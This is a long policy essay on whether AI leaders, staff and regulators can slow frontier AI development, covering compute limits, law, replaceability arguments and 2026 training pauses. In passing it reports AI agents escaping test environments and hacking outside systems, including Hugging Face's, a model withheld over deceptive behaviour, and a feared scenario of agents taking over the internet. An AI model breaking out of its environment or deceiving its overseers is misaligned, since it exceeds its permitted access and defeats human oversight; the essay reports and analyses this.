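Even complete control of chips would be less useful if developers needed fewer of them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the number.

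California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models count as frontier models. A chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to reach that threshold, so about 32,000 such chips could reach it in three months. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025, training a model of the same ability in three months would take about 5,300 chips a year later and 900 the year after that. An inspector can find 32,000 chips by their electricity use, but 900 would be much easier to hide.

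backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, draws the obvious conclusion on LessWrong, that this is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. A reply there points out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may well have used more.

A better reason to keep watching chips is that researchers also need them to find the algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. Halving C would reduce progress to 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its former speed. A developer could make up for this with 76% more research labour, which might be easy if AI did most of the research. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of the recent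 acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for growth in computing power for experiments, and so favours rules that limit it.

The exponents are rough guesses, but the distinction holds even if they are wrong. A limit on the size of the final training run does not cover most of the experiments that made the run efficient. Limiting a company's total computing power would affect both the run and the experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

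### What the law allows

The European Union has the strongest powers written specifically for AI. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing access to the European market would hurt Anthropic far more than the maximum fine. If the company's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate for a year, that fine would be about $2 billion, or 1.5% of the cash it held in October.

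Neither penalty directly stops a company from training a model in the United States and using it there. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests.

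The US Congress was considering three major bills in early December and had passed none of them. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside the companies and allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

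Until then, officials and campaigners have to use laws written for other purposes. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used procurement law, which can deprive a company of customers but doesn't stop it from training models. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five developers in November under California's rules on unfair business practices, asking a court to block further work on the most advanced models. So far, charity law has probably had the most influence on how a frontier developer is run. California's attorney general could set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring only because a charity controlled the company, and one result is that the safety committee can halt a release.

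### When the right to decide is enough

A formal right to stop a project works if the people who must carry out the order would rather obey than quit. Musk could probably halt training at SpaceX within hours. Some researchers might resign in protest, but that would be unlikely to restart the training.

Whether Anthropic could stop would depend on who wanted it to. If the founders, who also lead the company, decided to pause training for six months, ordinary shareholders could not outvote them, and the trust would have little reason to object. The founders would have both formal and effective control, and their main worry would be that a rival might overtake them. That may be enough to prevent a pause, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

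Suppose the trustees wanted the pause and the founders did not. The trust could legally replace its four directors, and the new majority could legally dismiss Dario Amodei. But the founders might persuade employees to help them overrule the trust, and competitors would be glad to hire anyone who left. Unless the trustees had already won over a large part of the staff, they would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in 2023.

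Speeding up a frontier AI company is easier than stopping one because fewer people have to agree. A new investor can add money without asking existing ones, and a supplier can deliver more chips without the trust's approval. For a stop to last, nearly everyone who could restart the work has to cooperate, including staff who could take what they know to another company.

The European Commission can legally keep a model off the EU market, but most of the leading developers and their computers are in America. The US government has jurisdiction over the companies, many of the data centres and Nvidia, but it has no law written to let it stop a training run.

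## Would someone else have built it anyway?

An engineer who could delay a model by resigning, or a founder who could order a pause, may see no point in it if a competitor would finish the work anyway. People use this thought as an excuse as well as a prediction. Spelled out in full, the replaceability argument has five steps:

1. If I don't build this, someone else will.
2. They will build it at about the same time.
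3. They will build it in about the same way.
4. So nothing would change if I stayed out of it.
5. So I am not answerable for the result.

The same reasoning can also reduce the credit a person gets for doing good. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would otherwise have taken the job, the first surgeon saved fewer than 100 additional lives by taking it. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, once treated this as a key idea but came to rely on it less. It noted that a skilled job often stays empty when a qualified person turns it down, and it objected that people use the argument to ignore the direct harm their work does. Frontier AI developers probably also struggle to fill their most senior research jobs, because few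 people have ever managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

### The gap to the runner-up

Suppose Alder, Birch and a third company, Cedar, are all working towards the same milestone. The table shows the month each would reach it.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | First arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Alder loses a top researcher | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| The researcher joins Birch and saves it a month | 8 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
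| Every company loses two months | 8 | 9 | 11 | 8 |

Losing the researcher delays Alder by two months, but Birch still reaches the milestone in month 7, so the date slips by only one month. Losing Alder's entire staff would not delay it any further. If a departure delays the leader by d months and the runner-up is g months behind, the milestone slips by d or g, whichever is smaller. A departure from Birch or Cedar doesn't change the date.

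This cap applies to people who act one at a time. If every company lost two months, the milestone would slip by the full two months. So each researcher can truthfully say that leaving would achieve little, even though an agreement covering all of them would achieve a lot.

The calculation also assumes that Birch's progress doesn't depend on Alder's. Suppose instead that Birch will reach the milestone in month 7 only by copying what Alder announces in month 6. On its own, Birch would need until month 12, and Cedar until month 14. If the researcher leaves, Alder arrives in month 8 and the milestone slips by the full two months. The relevant gap is how far behind the runner-up would be without the leader's work to copy, and anyone who sees only the two launch dates will underestimate it.

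A person's effect on how a company builds something has no such cap. The researcher may have persuaded Alder to make its model reason in plain English, so that people can check it for deception. If Birch wins with a model whose reasoning nobody can read, and later developers copy it, the difference could last for years even though the date moved by only a month. There could also be no difference, if Birch had already chosen the same design or a regulator required it. Knowing that Birch is one month behind doesn't help us tell which would happen.

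### Inventions with several inventors

Much of the support for replaceability comes from the history of invention. Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray got to the patent office. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* adds the light bulb, which Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented in 1880, and the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

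The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. In AI, a successful model attracts that attention. If other laboratories turned to large language models because OpenAI's had worked, they were not independent inventors, and their work is weak evidence that OpenAI was replaceable.

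In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy makes the simpler objection that such lists show only that independent discovery is possible, because nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas. A list of 148 cases would cover most of 200 inventions but hardly any of 10,000.

The technology writer Kelly (2010) cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who reanalysed the 1922 list and found that inventors were more or less interchangeable. Even if they were fully interchangeable, inventions would not be inevitable. Suppose all researchers are equally able, and each idea within reach gets an average of one independent discoverer over some period, with chance deciding which ideas get more. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events, 37% of the ideas get no discoverer, 37% get exactly one and 26% get two or more. So 58% of the discovered ideas would have had no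 second discoverer in that period.

Inventions made "at roughly the same time" can still be separated by a long gap. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s, but von Ohain's first flew in August 1939 and Whittle's in May 1941, 21 months later. A delay that long would be valuable to someone who wants a year to prepare for very powerful AI.

### When leaders and scientists die

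Unexpected deaths are a better test than lists because they remove a person at a roughly random time. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examines 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. It compares each country's average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the changes varied 31% more than they would have if leaders made no difference. The paper estimates that replacing an average leader with one better than about five-sixths of the others adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

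The effect was larger for leaders who could do more alone. For autocrats the estimate rose to 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature restrained them. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but their sample included only about 22 democratic leaders, so they could have missed a small one. In Mozambique, one of their most dramatic cases, income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death.

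If companies are like countries in this respect, Elon Musk should matter more to SpaceX than a chief executive with an independent board matters to another developer. However, no other country grows on Mozambique's behalf when a bad president holds it back, whereas Birch can reach Alder's milestone if Alder is held back. The national leaders' deaths are evidence that one person can change how an institution performs, but we can't infer from them when the first institution in a race will finish.

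For ordinary companies, the evidence is weaker. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 top managers who had worked for at least two of some 600 large American firms, to see whether their habits moved with them. Including the managers' identities in the analysis explained, on average, over four percentage points more of the variation in company policies, and about 11 points more of the variation in the number of acquisitions. The quarter of managers keenest on acquisitions were each associated with at least 0.44 extra acquisitions a year, when the average firm made about 0.7. Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that the managers caused these differences, because boards do not choose managers at random.

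Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to repeat this work and generally got weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to firms where those managers had never worked, and ran the same analysis on these invented careers. The invented careers seemed to explain company policies about as well as the real ones. Much of the original effect may therefore be a statistical artefact.

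Three finance professors, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce, studied chief executives who left because of death, ill health or, in some tests, ordinary retirement. Their sample covered 8,615 firms, and they found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after these departures (*Managers Who Lack Style*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011).

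That seriously weakens the idea that everything depends on the person at the top. But these figures would not reflect a decision to publish a training method or delay a model for safety tests. There is also a theoretical reason to expect individuals to matter more at an AI developer than at a supermarket chain. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos (2021) use a mathematical model to show that managers in complex environments direct their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise, so two similar managers may run very different firms.

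In the life sciences, the death of a leading researcher can change the direction of work in a field without reducing the amount for long. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Compared with similar areas whose stars lived, the number of papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the extra papers had fully made up for the missing ones. But the people who wrote them came largely from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and an unusually high share of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living star.

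In these areas, other people did the work, but they did it differently. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where costly equipment concentrates a field in a few large teams. Frontier AI now fits that description. A biologist with a new idea can apply for a grant, but an outsider who wants to train a rival to Claude needs billions of dollars. Fewer newcomers might therefore enter the field after a leading AI researcher dies.

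### The people who scaled up language models

Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Jared Kaplan led work on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. Both later co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues from the same projects. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2.

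Critics of this group say nobody else would have done it so soon. Google had invented the underlying design, and its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model. Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for a technology with such vague uses. Hao concludes that it took OpenAI's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Sam Altman's gift for raising money. Some critics guess that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI.

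The people involved gave three reasons for going ahead. They expected another company to do the same soon. They also wanted to have the most capable models first, to have time to make them safe, and Amodei argued for training GPT-3 as fast as possible but delaying its release. Finally, they feared a "hardware overhang", in which slow progress lets unused computing power build up until AI advances in a sudden, more dangerous jump. Paul Christiano, who worked with them at OpenAI, later wrote that this danger seemed real in hindsight, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed.

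Nvidia, Google and Microsoft all announced language models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-3 appeared, so other companies were more active than the critics suggest. But all of these models followed GPT-2, and the largest, Microsoft's, had 17 billion parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-3. Huawei announced a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters 11 months after OpenAI described GPT-3. This is good evidence that others could follow OpenAI, but weak evidence of when any of them would have built such a model first. Somebody else would probably have scaled up language models during the 2020s, since the design was public and chips were improving, but it could have happened a year or more later, which is a long delay in AI.

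The claim that a rival would soon have built the same model is hard to reconcile with the claim that being first would leave time to make it safe. If a rival was close, OpenAI's fast scaling did not speed up the technology by much, but it did not leave much time for safety work either. If OpenAI was far ahead, it had time for safety work only because nobody else was about to build the model. A leader could avoid this problem by keeping its model secret until a rival was ready to release one, because the technology would then become public no earlier than it otherwise would have. OpenAI instead published its methods and started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him about the release. The launch helped persuade Google's sister company DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

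Anthropic itself later held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot boom by eight months at most, and waiting longer could not have delayed it further.

The group also influenced how developers train chatbots. Amodei, Christiano and Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, helped write a 2017 paper on training AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Amodei wanted larger language models partly to try this method on them, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. The critics reply that customers and regulators would have forced any company to make its chatbot behave well. That is plausible for insults and other faults that everyone notices, but less so for dangers that only a specialist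 would look for.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

A person who went ahead may still be responsible even if refusing would have changed nothing. If two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but hardly anyone would excuse them.

The philosopher Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, discusses a scientist who wishes their country did no chemical weapons research, but takes a job doing it because someone else would if they didn't. A hired killer or a concentration camp guard could give the same excuse. Yet Glover thinks it is very hard to refute for people who judge actions only by their consequences, as he mostly does himself.

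People who say someone else would have built it sometimes mean only that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers them with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They later feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By this principle, if 1,000 engineers contribute equally to bringing a dangerous model forward by a year, each is responsible for almost nine hours of that year.

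Dividing up the harm doesn't help if someone else would step in, because then the villagers lose the beans whoever stays at home. For such cases, Glover looks at side effects. The scientist who refuses could do more useful research, while the replacement might not have chosen useful work anyway. A refusal on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly may become more deceitful in the rest of their life. Small effects can also grow, as when each vote for a minor party persuades others that it could win, and in AI each resignation might similarly make the next one easier.

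Glover admits that side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other job offer may do no good by turning the job down. The Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn thought that a brave person should still refuse to take part in a lie, even if the lie comes to rule the world. Glover suspects that this puts one's own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare, but also thinks we can admire someone's character while believing they chose wrongly. He adds that such people may do more good than they expect, because acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

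It can also be hard to say who is responsible for what a large organisation does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. GPT-3 depended on Amodei's plan, Altman's deal with Microsoft and the work of dozens of researchers, and each person involved could point to the others. Thompson rejected holding only the person at the top responsible, since that person may have known little about what subordinates did. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because this excuses everyone in it. He held people responsible for what they personally contributed, unless they could not have known better or had no real choice. By that standard, an engineer at Alder is not excused just because the company is also responsible.

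Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, once he knew there would be no German bomb. He was easily replaceable. The project employed more than 100,000 people and tested a bomb the following July, and his departure can hardly have delayed that test. It also set little example for his colleagues, because he had agreed not to tell them his reasons. Rotblat later wrote that some who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use it.

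Rotblat's influence came later. He turned to medical physics, and in 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. This fits Glover's point about being free to campaign, although several physicists who stayed on the project also became effective campaigners for arms control. The plant biologist Arthur Galston, whose early research the American military used to develop defoliants, concluded instead that scientists who worry about the consequences of their work should stay involved with it to the end. He helped persuade the government to stop spraying defoliants in Vietnam.

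Many AI researchers say they work for a frontier developer because they hope to make its models safer than their replacements would. They may well be right, but if so, they are not replaceable, and they cannot excuse whatever they do to make the same models more powerful by arguing that someone else would have done it anyway.

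## What happened when AI leaders and staff tried to slow down in 2026?

In 2026 several people with real power over frontier AI held back, usually for a few weeks, so we can compare what their competitors did with what the replaceability argument predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the companies were also dealing with security failures and preparing to sell shares, and either could have influenced what they did.

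### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Before 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It withdrew the promise in February, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused alone, others would continue, which is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company.

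The revised policy kept a weaker duty to slow down. When Anthropic has a lead, it must still "delay AI development and deployment as needed", according to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an essay on LessWrong. The delay lasts until the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead. In the example of Alder and Birch, a company one month ahead would have to delay for up to one month. This makes sense if a longer delay would only let a less careful rival overtake. But it means the delay can end because a rival has caught up, even if the company hasn't shown that the risk is contained.

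### The staff ask for a brake

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,171 people had signed it by the following day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, in case the world needs them, but did not ask their employers to slow down. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

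The 2026 statement was an unusual petition because many of its signers were in charge of AI companies or their research. They included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. In November 2023, OpenAI employees who wanted Altman back had threatened to resign and got their way within days. The 2026 statement contained no threat, and there was no obvious target for one.

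People who run training programmes may ask a government for the means to slow down because they can't do it themselves, or because they can but are unwilling to do it alone. Some signatories' comments support the second explanation. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, that knowledge can be enough to change what everyone does. But signing a statement is easy, so a signature should raise a rival's confidence only a little. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

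### Two pauses in August

The pauses that followed had a more immediate cause in July, when AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had not been involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It told the White House that it would delay the model's release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model tries out behaviour and learns from rewards. The largest planned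 run of this kind was still on hold, and OpenAI gave no date for restarting it.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety. The company's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical threshold, so a written rule seems to have worked the first time it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI then said it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI wants it to cover training as well as release. But because OpenAI can rewrite the framework, it binds the company only as much as its leaders want it to.

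Anthropic's conduct was harder to follow. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. At the beginning of September, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two statements may be about different models, but a rival who read only the first would have thought Anthropic had not slowed down. A pause that a company reveals only afterwards gives it time to fix its own problems but cannot encourage others to slow down while it lasts.

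Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered whether the staff statement had led to the pauses. The timing fits, but both companies had also just had incidents that could explain the pauses, and OpenAI's rule could explain its own. Staff may have had more influence through the risk that they would quit. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had already left.

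Altman and Amodei are bitter rivals, and Amodei has the more cautious reputation, but both paused in August after similar incidents. This suggests that the incidents explain the pauses better than either man's character does, and that another chief executive would probably have paused too.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that investigating the break-in used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. The new monitoring will use computing power for longer, at roughly 20% of what goes into running the monitored models. The delay was short. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. But OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety, on 3 September, less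 than four weeks after it first raised the alarm about Astra.

### The chief executives agree

According to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026), Pachocki said in early September that AI companies might have to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

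He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought the Hugging Face incident could have happened at any frontier developer, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents that behaved just as badly but were more capable might be able to take over the entire internet.

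Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Testing 2023 models for the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable of deception and cyberattacks, so researchers could study those problems directly. He thought an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

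His plan had three parts:

- Outside evaluators get the same sort of access to a company as its employees, and check that it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while keeping controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. They would not slow its research directly, but they could tell others whether a company was really pacing. In a stag hunt, that knowledge can be enough to get a rival to pace too.

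Axios reported the next day that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had agreed with Amodei within nine hours. Eleven weeks later Amodei was still asking Congress for a common speed limit, even though the quick agreement looks like a stag hunt about to succeed.

Part of the explanation is that the four men had agreed on a principle but not on a speed. Competition law was also an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei described some of the most useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support. President Trump did not want a slowdown that might lose the country its lead, but his administration was not wholly opposed to Amodei's plan. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence supported steps similar to embedding evaluators, and the US and China set up a hotline for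 reporting incidents. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed pacing through "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures, but said the company's concrete proposals would come later.

At the end of September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards. Giving up a planned release is a real sacrifice, and nobody outside the company seems to have forced it. But the sacrifice was temporary. About seven weeks later, on 17 November, the research group Epoch AI published tests of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

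### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

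*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused public releases of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. It was moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior researchers, from building models to safety and security. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

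Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The decision is therefore better evidence than the August pauses that leaders can choose to slow down. But Anthropic was under public pressure. In the month of the announcement, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day it joined the stock market, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. The delay may have been partly a response to these critics.

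Investors did not punish Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, reaching $98.85, after briefly falling below their initial price of $83 the week before (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The LessWrong essay on Anthropic's policy had imagined a pause costing the company perhaps $2 billion of its value a day, but in that scenario Anthropic had to stop much more of its work. Shareholders may have decided that a more careful company was a better investment, or that six weeks was too short to matter. One morning's trading can't distinguish these explanations, and it is little evidence of how shareholders would react to a year's delay.

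### What carried on

None of the measures stopped a company's AI research altogether.

| | What the company held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | The sale of existing models |
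| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The development of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and development |

Anthropic also went ahead with its listing in November, when at least some users had access to new versions of its leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process he wanted to restrict.

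In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computing power for their later training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so damaging that an employee would expose it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably if they are allowed to see the original schedule and publish what they find.

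### Did the frontier slow down?

Progress was fast throughout the year. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, frontier models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version of the test and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. These scores don't show whether progress would have been even faster without the pauses. They also come too early to reflect Anthropic's latest delay, which affects a model that wouldn't have been released before 2027.

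The best available estimate of the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay is a forecast. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a mathematical model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. In the median result, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

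The figure is small because Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, so the model they start training in January can be better than the one they would have started in November. They mainly lose the new model's help with their research. If that help would have made research 5% faster, going without it for 42 days would set them back 5% of 42 days' progress, or about two days. Amodei said smaller-scale research would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

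Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks is a long time for a company that wants to launch before its rivals, but delaying one training run has little effect on when the technology becomes dangerous.

Anthropic's 14-day wait may have a larger effect, since it applies to every new model that advances the frontier. If the company kept to it while AI takes over AI research, Lifland's model predicts a median delay of about two weeks in AI becoming able to do all of that research, and four weeks in it becoming able to do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least at first. In the model, that delays the first milestone by a median of about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates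 have wide ranges and depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

### Could they just stop?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said AI leaders who want a slowdown could just stop. He is largely right that they have that control. Altman and Amodei paused training when they chose to, and Anthropic's founders have enough votes to continue a pause even if ordinary shareholders object. The dispute is about whether stopping alone would do any good.

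In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that he and his colleagues would stop if they no longer believed that.

One of StanislavKrym's readers illustrated this reasoning with numbers. Suppose things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. Anthropic should then carry on, despite a 20% risk of disaster. But this assumes that others will ignore a pause. Suppose instead that a pause has probability q of leading to a coordinated slowdown, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping then gives a chance of 0.95q + 0.6(1 − q), which is more than 80% if q is above about 57%. With these numbers,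 an executive who thinks rivals will probably not follow should keep going.

The weak point in this calculation is the 20-point difference between Anthropic and everyone else, which is what Anthropic's supporters believe. If OpenAI's leaders think equally well of themselves, by the same calculation they should carry on too, and each company will take a risk that it considers justified only because the other is careless.

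Amodei also argues that staying at the frontier lets a company show that safer practices are workable, and that competition will then make others copy them. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI and Anthropic showed signs of such competition in 2026, when each paused training and introduced similar systems for monitoring its models.

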